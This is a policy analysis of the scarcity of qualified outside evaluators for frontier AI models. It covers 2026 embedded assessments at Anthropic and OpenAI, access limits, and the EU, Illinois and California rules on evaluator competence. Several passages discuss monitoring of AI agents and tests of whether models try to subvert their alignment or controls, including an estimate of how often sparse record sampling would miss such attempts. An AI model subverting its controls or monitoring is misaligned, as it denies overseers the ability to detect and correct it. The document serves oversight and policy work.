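That gap is reasonable evidence that the market pays extra for difficult judgement. The average premium is less convincing, because people are more likely to join a platform if it pays better than their job, and those who would have earned less never enter the data. Short-term work may also pay more per hour because it offers no holidays, pension or security. The company benefits if customers believe that experts are scarce, and Esposito and Zhang describe the detailed wage study as still in preparation, so its methods are hard for others to check. The list of fields also omits biosecurity and cybersecurity. The data therefore can't show how rare it is for a virologist to know elicitation, and a premium of 50% would in any case suggest a shortage of such people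 more than a near absence of them.

The model also suits some assessments better than others. It concerns benchmarks that rank the best AI systems, which need ever harder questions. Dangerous-capability assessments often have a different purpose, such as finding out whether a system can help a novice overcome a particular obstacle. The obstacle doesn't change as AI systems improve. Once a system can clearly overcome it, harder questions about it add little, and the assessor needs evidence about real people instead. Rising costs matter more when assessing what the most capable attackers could do. SecureBio's tests of rare biological knowledge and UK AISI's longest cyber tasks both fit the model in this respect.

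### Too little talent or too little demand?

If producers underinvest, part of the shortage may come from a lack of paid work rather than a lack of able people. Few specialists will spend a year learning elicitation if only a handful of organisations might hire them afterwards. An article in Fortune (2026) takes this view, acknowledging that developers hold most of the expertise in frontier AI safety but arguing that technical talent is not lacking, with METR as one example. It argues that the FRONTIER Act, an American bill that would require outside verification of large developers, would make verification a field of its own and attract engineers, cybersecurity researchers and auditors.

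METR shows that talented people will work outside the AI developers, but it is not evidence about the supply of virologists. If demand for evaluators rose, software engineers and penetration testers could move into evaluation within months. A programme that needed people with ten years of experience handling viruses would have to recruit from those who already have it, however much it paid, because training more would take a decade. Lack of demand is therefore a more convincing explanation for the shortage in cybersecurity than in biology, though better-paid jobs could still persuade existing virologists to learn elicitation.

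Brundage and colleagues doubt that outside organisations could immediately meet demand if every frontier developer wanted the most thorough kind of audit. They expect broad coverage only for less demanding audits, and warn that asking for more than the field can supply encourages auditors to do less careful work.

### The same people and the same outlook

The pool is small partly because many of the people in it have ties to the companies. Kalkar and colleagues, citing the Ada Lovelace Institute's report, write that qualified evaluators overlap heavily with the staff of frontier developers and the evaluators those developers already hire. They also quote Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who wrote for the Center for Democracy & Technology in September 2026 that many evaluators have "much cultural or social entanglement" with developers' employees. The two groups often share professional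 and social circles and hold similar views about which AI risks matter. Bogen and her co-authors fear that this could produce an ideological "monoculture" and weaken scrutiny.

Kalkar and colleagues give no figure for the overlap. They think current plans for outside verification focus too much on catastrophic risks and too little on everyday harms, but the concern doesn't depend on agreeing with them about that. Two evaluators who learned threat modelling from the same colleagues may overlook the same route to harm, even if both are excellent at eliciting capabilities and neither has a financial interest in the result.

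A group of evaluators is less useful when its members tend to make the same errors. Suppose 20 people each estimate how much a model would help an attacker, and the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.3, which is a guess. Their average is then only as reliable as the average of about three people whose errors are unrelated (20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3)). The number of evaluators can therefore overstate the supply of independent judgement. The example also suggests that a newcomer from a hospital laboratory or a police cyber unit may add more than another former employee of a developer, even if the latter is slightly better at elicitation.

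Former employees of AI developers have knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere. Someone who has tested models inside a company is more likely to know which settings it uses, where its tools tend to fail and what a suspiciously low score looks like. Excluding all former employees would make the remaining evaluators more independent but could make them easier to mislead. This trade-off would be less severe if more domain specialists learned elicitation without first working for a developer.

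## What does the shortage do to third-party evaluation, and how much is due to access, time and money?

In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. By November six METR staff had office space at Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside organisations. Outside assessment can evidently grow quickly when developers allow it. But nearly all of this growth was in alignment work, which examines whether models act as their developers intend and whether the developers would notice if they did not. There was no comparable growth in biology and cybersecurity, where evaluators most need both elicitation skill and domain expertise.

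### The outside assessments of 2026

Until 2026, third-party evaluators mostly tested models remotely, shortly before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls METR's March exercise the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. METR then worked at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. METR lists a further joint exercise at OpenAI, which it published in October.

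Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators on 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" soon afterwards. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, describes the arrangement Anthropic announced in October. OpenAI named its assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which thezvi quotes at length. Two of the assessors published their own terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

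| Assessor and developer | People | Duration | Subject | Access | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | 1 | 3 weeks | Monitoring of internal agents | Some monitoring and security systems | Small pilot, narrow range of activity |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | 3 | 6 days on site | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face breach | Incident material | No queries to the model involved, no direct access to infrastructure data |
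| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, published October | 2 | 3 weeks | Monitoring for misaligned behaviour | Internal monitoring system | Not given |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | 6 | Ongoing | Risk levels, incidents and practices | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, autumn | Not given | Not given | Chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Lowest of three tiers | Narrow scope, approval needed to publish |
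| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | 6 | 4 months | Whether models try to subvert their alignment or controls | Selected models, training records and staff | OpenAI may withhold information |
| METR at OpenAI, agreed November | Not given | Not given | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, training and test records | Narrower than METR had proposed |
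| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Not given | 6 weeks | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | No publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, agreed November | Not given | Not given | Models' inner workings during training | "Deep access", not defined further | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The exercises METR had finished by October were small. At five working days a week, the two three-week exercises took about 15 and 30 person-days, and the on-site part of the Hugging Face investigation took 18. Apollo's six people could provide 24 person-months if they all work on the pilot full time.

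Limits on access, time, staff and method all affected the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI first gave the three researchers two days on site and then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Because they couldn't query the model involved, they couldn't try to reproduce its behaviour. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". More people or more days would have reduced that problem. But one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said they also lacked good approaches for understanding what many agents working together were doing and aiming at. Neither better access nor more hiring would immediately close that gap in method.

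### Why embedded work centres on alignment

Of the assessments in the table, only SecureBio's concerns biological or chemical weapons, and none is mainly about how useful a model would be to a hacker. METR's task at Anthropic is broader than the others, but Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

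A shortage of biologists who understand elicitation could explain this pattern, but the nature of the risks is also a reason. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model is too late to catch harm that arises while the developer uses the model internally. Such harm also depends on the developer's monitors and procedures, which an outsider can't examine through a remote connection. Charnock and colleagues likewise focus on developers' internal use of AI because they consider the risk urgent and feasible to assess, and on-site access especially valuable for assessing it.

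To test whether a model could help a novice grow a virus, an evaluator needs a version without refusals, enough time and tokens, and freedom to publish the result. Embedded access at the developer's office is less important, and SecureBio had already tested a no-refusals version of GPT-5.6 Sol from outside the company. Embedded access would still help a biologist who wanted to read the developer's own test records or find out how hard its staff had tried to elicit an ability.

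Independent coverage of misuse therefore depends mostly on other arrangements. UK AISI and the contractor Irregular test cyber abilities, while SecureBio and the government institutes cover biology. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, which later became Irregular, as its outside testers. None of the three private organisations specialises in biology. Another reply in the survey doesn't name the organisations used, so outsiders can't count how many risks third parties cover at every developer.

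OpenAI may add biologists later. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company plans further embedded work with organisations of "diverse expertise".

The clearest documented gap in third-party evaluation is in the chemical and biological risk assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. Before releasing the model, Anthropic concluded that it couldn't replace the scarce expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version to assess other risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risk. On the public evidence, the review agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but it called the absence of third parties "highly concerning".

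A complete lack of qualified testers can't explain this gap, because SecureBio had tested a model from one of Anthropic's rivals before its release only months earlier. SecureBio may have had no staff free, or Anthropic may not have asked, but the public record doesn't show which.

### SecureBio's review at the lowest tier

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may still require redactions, but evaluators may challenge these in public. The top tier adds access similar to an employee's, with similar publication terms to the middle tier. METR is in the top tier and SecureBio is in the lowest.

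SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 risk report, having published a pilot review of the material on those weapons from an earlier report. NDTV's account of the current review mentions no new tests of the models. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review.

METR's review of another chapter suggests that a reviewer can learn a lot from documents. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR did not need access to a model to object to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, or to find that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

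But METR also wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. SecureBio also has its own tests, but they help most if it can run them on the models the chapter covers.

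The evidence may also be too thin to support a useful review. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied mainly on experts who worked with the model and found its judgement, ideas and technical guidance lacking. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Suppose one qualified expert in five would discover a serious use for the model. A group of three would miss it about half the time (0.8^3 = 51%), and a group of ten about 11% of the time. If the August chapter relies on similarly small groups, SecureBio can point out the weakness but can't fix it by reading the chapter.

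In one of the automated tests, a task on designing RNA sequences, people had up to two or three hours, while the model had one million tokens, two hours of tool use and a graphics processor. The review of Mythos 5.1 estimated that the people had two to ten times more resources, which raises a question about how fully the test elicited the model's abilities. The review cited a price of $50 for the tokens and wages of $150 to $250 an hour. The estimate is loose, since those prices alone would give a ratio of 6 to 15 for someone who worked two to three hours.

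Even equal spending would not guarantee good elicitation. The review makes a more useful request, that Anthropic show how the score changes as the model gets more tokens. If Anthropic hasn't run the test with larger token budgets, someone has to rerun it with them.

A reviewer's conclusion may also depend on how the threshold is worded. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic states that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. A reviewer who accepts the new wording could therefore find the chapter sound, while one who prefers the old wording might think the models need stronger safeguards.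 Choosing between the two wordings requires a view on how much a weapons programme depends on a few rare experts. It is unclear whether SecureBio's narrow scope allows it to address that choice.

SecureBio may also be reviewing some of its own work. According to hugobowne's unofficial notes in *SecureBio*, the organization helped develop several automated tests that Anthropic used for Claude Mythos Preview, including the Virology Capabilities Test and the test of getting past DNA suppliers' checks. If Anthropic used the same tests for the August report, SecureBio knows their weaknesses better than almost anyone, but it may be slower to question whether they were the right tests. The same notes name Deloitte and Signature Science, a scientific contractor, as co-developers of another set of virology tasks, so Anthropic could probably have found a second reviewer with relevant experience.

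### Which effects are documented?

A shortage of people with both skills would plausibly have four effects on outside assessment. Each is visible to some extent, but the public evidence doesn't establish that the shortage caused it:

| Effect | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risks covered | Anthropic disclosed no outside chemical or biological assessment of Mythos 5.1 before release | No suitable evaluator was free |
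| Review in place of fresh tests | SecureBio is reviewing Anthropic's chapter | SecureBio would run more tests if it had more staff |
| Little replication | Most assessments in 2026 examined different systems or questions | Too few organisations can repeat each other's work |
| Dependence on a few organisations | METR took part in five of the nine assessments listed above | Developers couldn't find equally able alternatives |

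METR tested monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks each and uncovered new vulnerabilities both times. The tests come close to replication, but neither can confirm the other because they covered different companies' systems. At OpenAI, METR and Apollo will both look for misbehaviour that arises in training, which may provide a partial check if they examine some of the same models.

METR's role is even larger than the table shows. It also reviewed two other sections of Anthropic's August risk report, in October and November, and evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. Anything METR's methods miss could therefore affect several conclusions about Anthropic, much as one fault in Irregular's test environment affected four developers.

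Concentration also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A worse breach at an organisation with access to two rival developers' internal systems could harm both developers. On-site work reduces this risk because the developer can keep sensitive material on its own hardware.

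Precautions against leaks also take up staff. Clubic reports that METR's team at Anthropic is kept separate even from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. The team's six people would be between 12% and 29% of METR's January staff, depending on the estimate of its size. Six-person teams at four developers would require 24 people, about half of METR's staff on the higher estimate and more than its entire staff on the lower one.

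Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people are enough even for one developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that a team this small would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and contrasts it with the resident teams that examine large banks. His objection is about the number of people, so if he is right, an embedded team of that size would leave much of a large developer unexamined even if every member had both elicitation skill and domain expertise.

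### The case that access matters more

The dispute over whether evaluators lack ability or access is at least two years old. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that METR had piloted informal tests with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and had received some non-public access and free compute, but had no formal arrangements. In a 2024 online discussion, a commenter who referred to Anthropic as "we" said they knew of no third party that could then carry out a strong audit, and cited METR's own disclaimer. Another replied that METR had also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

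A commenter writing for METR acknowledged that it had limited capacity and couldn't promise every leading developer a thorough evaluation at short notice. But they thought developers' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise, especially for tasks that need little labour, such as commenting on a test plan or placing an observer inside a company.

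Both sides had an interest in their answer, since one worked for a company that had not arranged such audits and the other for an organisation that wanted access. The two claims are compatible, because METR might have been able to do much more than developers allowed even if nobody could have audited all of Anthropic in 2024.

OpenAI's agreements in 2026 are the best evidence for the METR commenter's view, because the evaluators were willing to examine more than OpenAI let them. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but OpenAI agreed to one that starts with a single training run. METR also said in October that outside experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. Transluce says that its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" and that OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests.

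OpenAI also restricts conversations. It keeps a list of employees with whom Apollo may have substantive discussions, and nobody from the four organisations can read its internal Slack messages, Boise State Public Radio reported. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Apollo may ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

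Such limits can weaken a finding however skilled the evaluators are. Suppose a model tried to subvert its controls ten times during internal use, and Apollo could examine a random 5% of the records. Apollo would have a 60% chance (0.95^10) of seeing none of the attempts. If OpenAI chose the records, an absence of attempts would be even harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale researchers expect the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

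Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI recently dismissed, said outside auditors had been negotiating with the company over small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why the negotiations were necessary after Altman's promise. OpenAI responded to criticism of the programme by saying that embedded assessment has no settled standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships.

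Developers have some good reasons for caution. A source told Reuters that information companies regard as vital intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR partly because METR's evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share such details when they really matter. These concerns justify some redactions and security checks, but they are a weaker reason for letting a developer decide which of its employees an assessor may interview.

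### Time and money

Time was already short in remote testing, where Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation. A developer may also limit how fast outsiders can query a model. Running 100 tasks ten times each, with 50 million tokens per run, would use 50 billion tokens. At a limit of 10 million tokens a minute, the test would take about three and a half days, which is longer than the window, and hiring more evaluators would not speed it up.

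A short window also reduces the number of experts an evaluator can get. Many virologists who help with assessments have other jobs. If each of 20 suitable experts had a 10% chance of being free during a three-day window, an evaluator could expect to get two. With two months' notice, that chance might rise to 60%, and the evaluator could expect 12. These figures are guesses, but developers could ease this kind of shortage by giving more notice, without anyone learning a new skill.

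The effect is strongest for expert red teaming and uplift studies, which biological assessments rely on heavily, and weaker for automated tests that one person can start and leave running. A three-day window rules out a laboratory trial.

Money seems to be less of an obstacle for METR. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If an embedded evaluator cost $500,000 a year, which is a guess, a team of six would cost $3 million a year. METR plans to spend the money on autonomous capabilities, monitoring, risk assessments and incident investigations, among other things. Biology isn't on its list, so the funding may widen the gap between how much outsiders can do in alignment and how much they can do in biology.

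Because of rules on independence, the source of an evaluator's money matters too. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing and provides equipment and workspace. Clubic reports that Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no stake in the company and don't depend on it financially. An organisation that meets these conditions needs grants, government funding or enough other customers, and a small biosecurity group may find these harder to get than METR did.

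### How to tell the explanations apart

If access is the main limit, coverage should grow soon after developers grant it, as it did in alignment. Anthropic announced METR's six-person team 33 days after Amodei's commitment. OpenAI took 65 days to announce its assessors, but the reported disputes during that time were over access and publication, and there was no sign of trouble finding people. METR also received new funding before the expansion, so the growth can't be attributed to access alone. But METR could evidently find six suitable people within weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage in its own field. The calculation of METR's staffing suggests that people would become the main limit if several more developers offered the same access.

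Nobody has run the same test in biology. SecureBio's low tier could reflect a lack of staff, caution on Anthropic's part, or a plan to start small. If Anthropic offers more access and SecureBio soon runs its own tests on unreleased models, access was probably the main obstacle. If SecureBio has to decline, or can only review more documents, the shortage is the more likely obstacle. Developers could check this in cybersecurity too, by offering Irregular and its competitors several weeks for a test and seeing whether those firms can staff it.

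Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports but has not done so, according to The Next Web. If it requested an audit of the chemical and biological chapter, the number of qualified organisations that applied would be better evidence about the shortage than any available estimate of the workforce.

Evaluators' own records would also help. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. A similar record of work that evaluators turned down for lack of staff would show the effect of the shortage. In 2024, the METR commenter expected that when METR was too busy to do an evaluation, METR and the developer would usually want to say so. METR's listed updates for 2026 include no such notice, though METR may handle these cases privately. SecureBio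 could make the most useful disclosure by stating how many assessments it declined, and whether it lacked biologists, people skilled in elicitation, or time.

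## Who counts as a qualified evaluator under the rules on outside assessment?

AI developers have mostly decided for themselves which outsiders are competent to assess their models. Rules in Europe and several American states are beginning to define competence. Only the European rules clearly call for both skill in testing models and expertise in the risk being assessed, and they set out what a developer may do if it can't find anyone who has both.

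### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and extra duties on those who develop the most advanced models. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool. They may also use other methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) points out. The criteria for outside evaluators appear in the Code's safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which applies to only a few developers.

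The chapter names four risks that developers who sign the Code must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Both the developer's own staff and "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" must test a model for such risks. The external evaluators need significant domain expertise in the risk they are testing for and must be "technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations". They also need suitable information security and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see.

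A virologist who has never tested a model would therefore not qualify alone, and neither would an elicitation specialist who knows no biology. Because the expertise has to match the risk, a firm that qualifies to test for cyberattacks may not qualify to test for biological weapons. The criteria don't mention elicitation by name, but the Code requires all these evaluations to use state-of-the-art elicitation. Evaluators must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model, so they have to know those people's methods and be able to reproduce them.

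The Code probably doesn't require any one person to have both skills. Its staffing rules require evaluation teams to "combine technical expertise with relevant domain knowledge", so a virologist and an engineer who work together could meet the requirement. The rules also refer to the staff of outside evaluators, which suggests that an evaluator can be an organisation. The developer may rely on an outside evaluator's own assurance that it has enough staff.

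The Code lists indicative qualifications for team members: a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having designed a recognised evaluation method for the risk, or three years' work in a relevant field. Any one of these can count as evidence of technical expertise, domain knowledge or both. A PhD in virology is good evidence of domain knowledge, but it doesn't show that its holder can get a model to perform at its best. A developer that checked only whether each team member had a listed qualification could therefore end up with a team of biologists and nobody skilled in elicitation.

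Outside evaluators must also have adequate access, time and resources. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Irregular says it usually gets 48 to 72 hours. The Code also calls for engineering support to find software faults and refusals that lower a score. This would help a domain expert who might otherwise miss them.

### When a developer can't find an evaluator

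The Code has two exceptions. Under one, a developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the new model is at least about as safe as an earlier one that has already gone through the process. The developer must foresee no materially different route to harm, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. A developer's most capable new model will rarely qualify.

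The other exception applies when a developer can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It may then rely on its own tests, but it must consider the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code doesn't specify how large an allowance to make. Suppose a developer's own tests show a 30% success rate on a dangerous task and its limit is 50%. The model stays below the limit if the developer assumes that an outside evaluator might have raised the result by 10 points, but could exceed it if the developer assumes 25. Either assumption is plausible, since better set-ups have produced gains of both sizes on ordinary benchmarks, but the developer has an interest in choosing the smaller one.

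Some exception like this is hard to avoid, because without one a shortage of biologists who can test models could hold up every major release. But it also gives developers a reason to search half-heartedly. A call for evaluators that offers low pay, little access or an impossible start date might attract nobody even if qualified people exist. The EU's AI Office could tell a real shortage from a bad offer by asking developers for the terms of the call and the replies they received.

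Anthropic disclosed no outside chemical or biological assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. To comply with the Code, a signatory in that position would need to qualify for one of the exceptions or have an outside evaluation it hadn't disclosed.

### What an Illinois auditor has to know

Illinois instead has an outsider check whether the developer obeys the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, these companies must hire an independent third party every year to do the audit. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), calls this the first American law to require such audits. Similar laws in California and New York only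 require developers to describe how they use third parties.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. This condition applies to the firm and, read literally, would be met if the firm had hired such people before. However, the audit report must list everyone involved, so readers could notice if no specialist took part. The Act doesn't require elicitation skill, knowledge of biology or experience of attacking networks.

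Much of the audit needs none of these. An auditor can check whether a developer published its safety framework, explained any major change within 30 days and listed each new model's release date and supported languages. The auditor does need experience of how companies work to assess whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the framework.

Other parts are harder than they look. Developers must comply with their own frameworks, so if a framework promises thorough elicitation, an auditor has to know what that involves. The same section of the Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. An auditor who takes this ban seriously would need a biologist to judge a claim that a model can't give expert-level help with a pathogen.

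The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also raises technical questions. It excludes information publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form. Deciding whether a model's advice on a failed experiment is "substantially similar" to a published protocol takes knowledge of laboratory work. The definition covers cyberattacks only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, so UK AISI's simulated networks would be more relevant than a study of how much a model helps a human hacker.

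An auditor could avoid most of these questions by confirming only that the developer ran the tests it promised and recorded the results. Such an audit might find full compliance even if poor elicitation made all the results too low. The Act says audits must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, so whether audits catch this problem depends largely on whether those standards and practices come to include checking the quality of tests.

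Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to meet the rules on competence and independence at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or independence. Illinois thus adds auditing to the skills an outside assessor needs. The law firm suggests that companies that audit cybersecurity or algorithms could learn about frontier models by 2028. That might produce auditors who understand computer security, but few who understand biology.

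### California's designation and registry

California's SB 813 creates a state designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which check AI systems against set criteria. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop the application requirements and criteria by 1 January 2028. This deadline applies only to the agency, although Kalkar and colleagues describe it as the date by which organisations must obtain the designation.

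The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, can identify suitable metrics and methods, and employs or engages people with "sufficient technical expertise". The law doesn't specify how much expertise is sufficient or mention knowledge of a particular risk. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It may also consult academics and other government bodies. Unless it brings in biologists and security practitioners, the criteria could easily concentrate on general AI skills.

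Earlier drafts were more specific about risks. According to the bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one draft required applicants to explain how they would deal with cybersecurity, biological and other weapons threats, persuasion, and autonomous models. An organisation would have struggled to write a convincing plan without some domain expertise. Another version, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, separated a "minimum compliance standard" from an "advanced safety standard", which could have let an accountant do simpler work without qualifying for safety assessments. Neither provision is in the final law.

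The final law also doesn't require any developer to use an IVO. An early draft gave developers a strong incentive to use one, because courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. Demand for designated IVOs may therefore be modest even after the criteria exist.

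A second law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering. The official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes fees, reporting duties and rules on independence, but no test of competence. A client would learn from registration who an auditor is and where to report misconduct, but not whether the auditor can elicit a model's abilities or understands virology.

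SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If the registry uses the same definition, an organisation that only tests models may not need to register.

Legislators loosened the registry's independence rules before passing the bill. A draft had barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company only during the audit, and generally bans interests that would impair their independence. This leaves more people eligible, including recent developer employees who know how the tests work, but auditors can more easily hope for a job with the company they are auditing.

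### Pilots, bills and voluntary promises

A Connecticut law passed in May 2026, HB 5222, lets the state choose up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) for a pilot. According to Kalkar and colleagues, these "expert-led" organisations will assess AI systems against standards the state sets, and companies that pass may use the result to support their case in a civil lawsuit. Participation is voluntary. With only five places to fill, the state could examine each applicant closely, but the pilot focuses on AI systems in use, so assessors may need more expertise in consumer services than in virology. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

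Ohio's HB 628 would let organisations choose which risks they assess and require methods rigorous enough for those risks. The state could withdraw a licence if the methods became obsolete. This rule would suit elicitation, because a method that was good two years ago may seriously underestimate a new model's capabilities. However, the licence would be voluntary.

At the federal level, the FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce. Its sponsors introduced it in July 2026, and it was still a bill when Kalkar and colleagues compiled their October list. The bill would also ask CAISI to develop evaluation frameworks and standards, which could eventually define what an assessor must know. A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI itself license IVOs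 and would protect them from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That protection might attract more organisations to the work, but it would also weaken their incentive to do it well.

The White House Accord of September 2026, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). If a company appointed an auditor without the necessary expertise, nobody could enforce the accord in court. Kalkar and colleagues regard the accord as an endorsement of self-regulation that "risks cheapening IVOs".

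Anthropic has its own conditions for embedded evaluators, which cover expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish. It wants evaluators who don't depend on it financially, which appears stricter than the laws in Illinois and California. Those laws let a developer pay its assessor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But Anthropic also judges whether an evaluator meets its conditions, and its choice of Accenture showed that others may disagree about expertise. Anthropic also doesn't give every evaluator the same freedom to publish, since SecureBio needs approval.

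The instruments differ most in what they say about domain expertise:

| Instrument | Skill in testing models | Domain expertise | Who must have the competence | Duty to use an outside assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Skill and experience | Significant, for each risk | Evaluator, apparently as an organisation | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Technical expertise in frontier AI safety | Not mentioned | Firm, through staff or contractors | Yes, from 2028 |
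| California SB 813 | Ability to assess risks and choose methods | Not mentioned | Organisation, through the people it engages | No |
| California AB 1405 | No test in the official summary | No test in the official summary | Not applicable | No |

### When demand will rise

The rules take effect over several years:

| Date | What happens | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models | Stronger pressure to obtain outside tests |
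| 1 January 2027 | Large developers must file disclosure statements in Illinois | Little direct demand |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois audits begin, and California's criteria for IVOs are due | First compulsory American audits |
| 1 January 2029 | California's registry is due, and unregistered auditors may no longer do covered audits | Possibly fewer auditors |

The Code could create much more work for specialists than Illinois's rules, because it applies separately to each model and each risk. If eight developers each released three models a year that needed full testing for all four risks, they would need 96 outside evaluations. Those developers would need eight audits under Illinois's rules, or 16 assessments under the FRONTIER AI Act.

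Half of the 96 evaluations would concern cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If each took three people 20 business days, these 48 evaluations would occupy about 13 people full time, at 220 working days a year. But releases don't arrive evenly, and if four developers released models in the same month, they would need 24 people at once for these two risks. All the inputs are guesses, and the estimate leaves out laboratory trials, which take much longer.

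Illinois will instead create demand for people who can review documents and controls. Some may come from the small organisations that test models, which already employ technical experts in frontier safety. A compliance audit that needs neither elicitation skill nor knowledge of biology could then take time from one of the few teams that have both.

### Strict or loose qualifications

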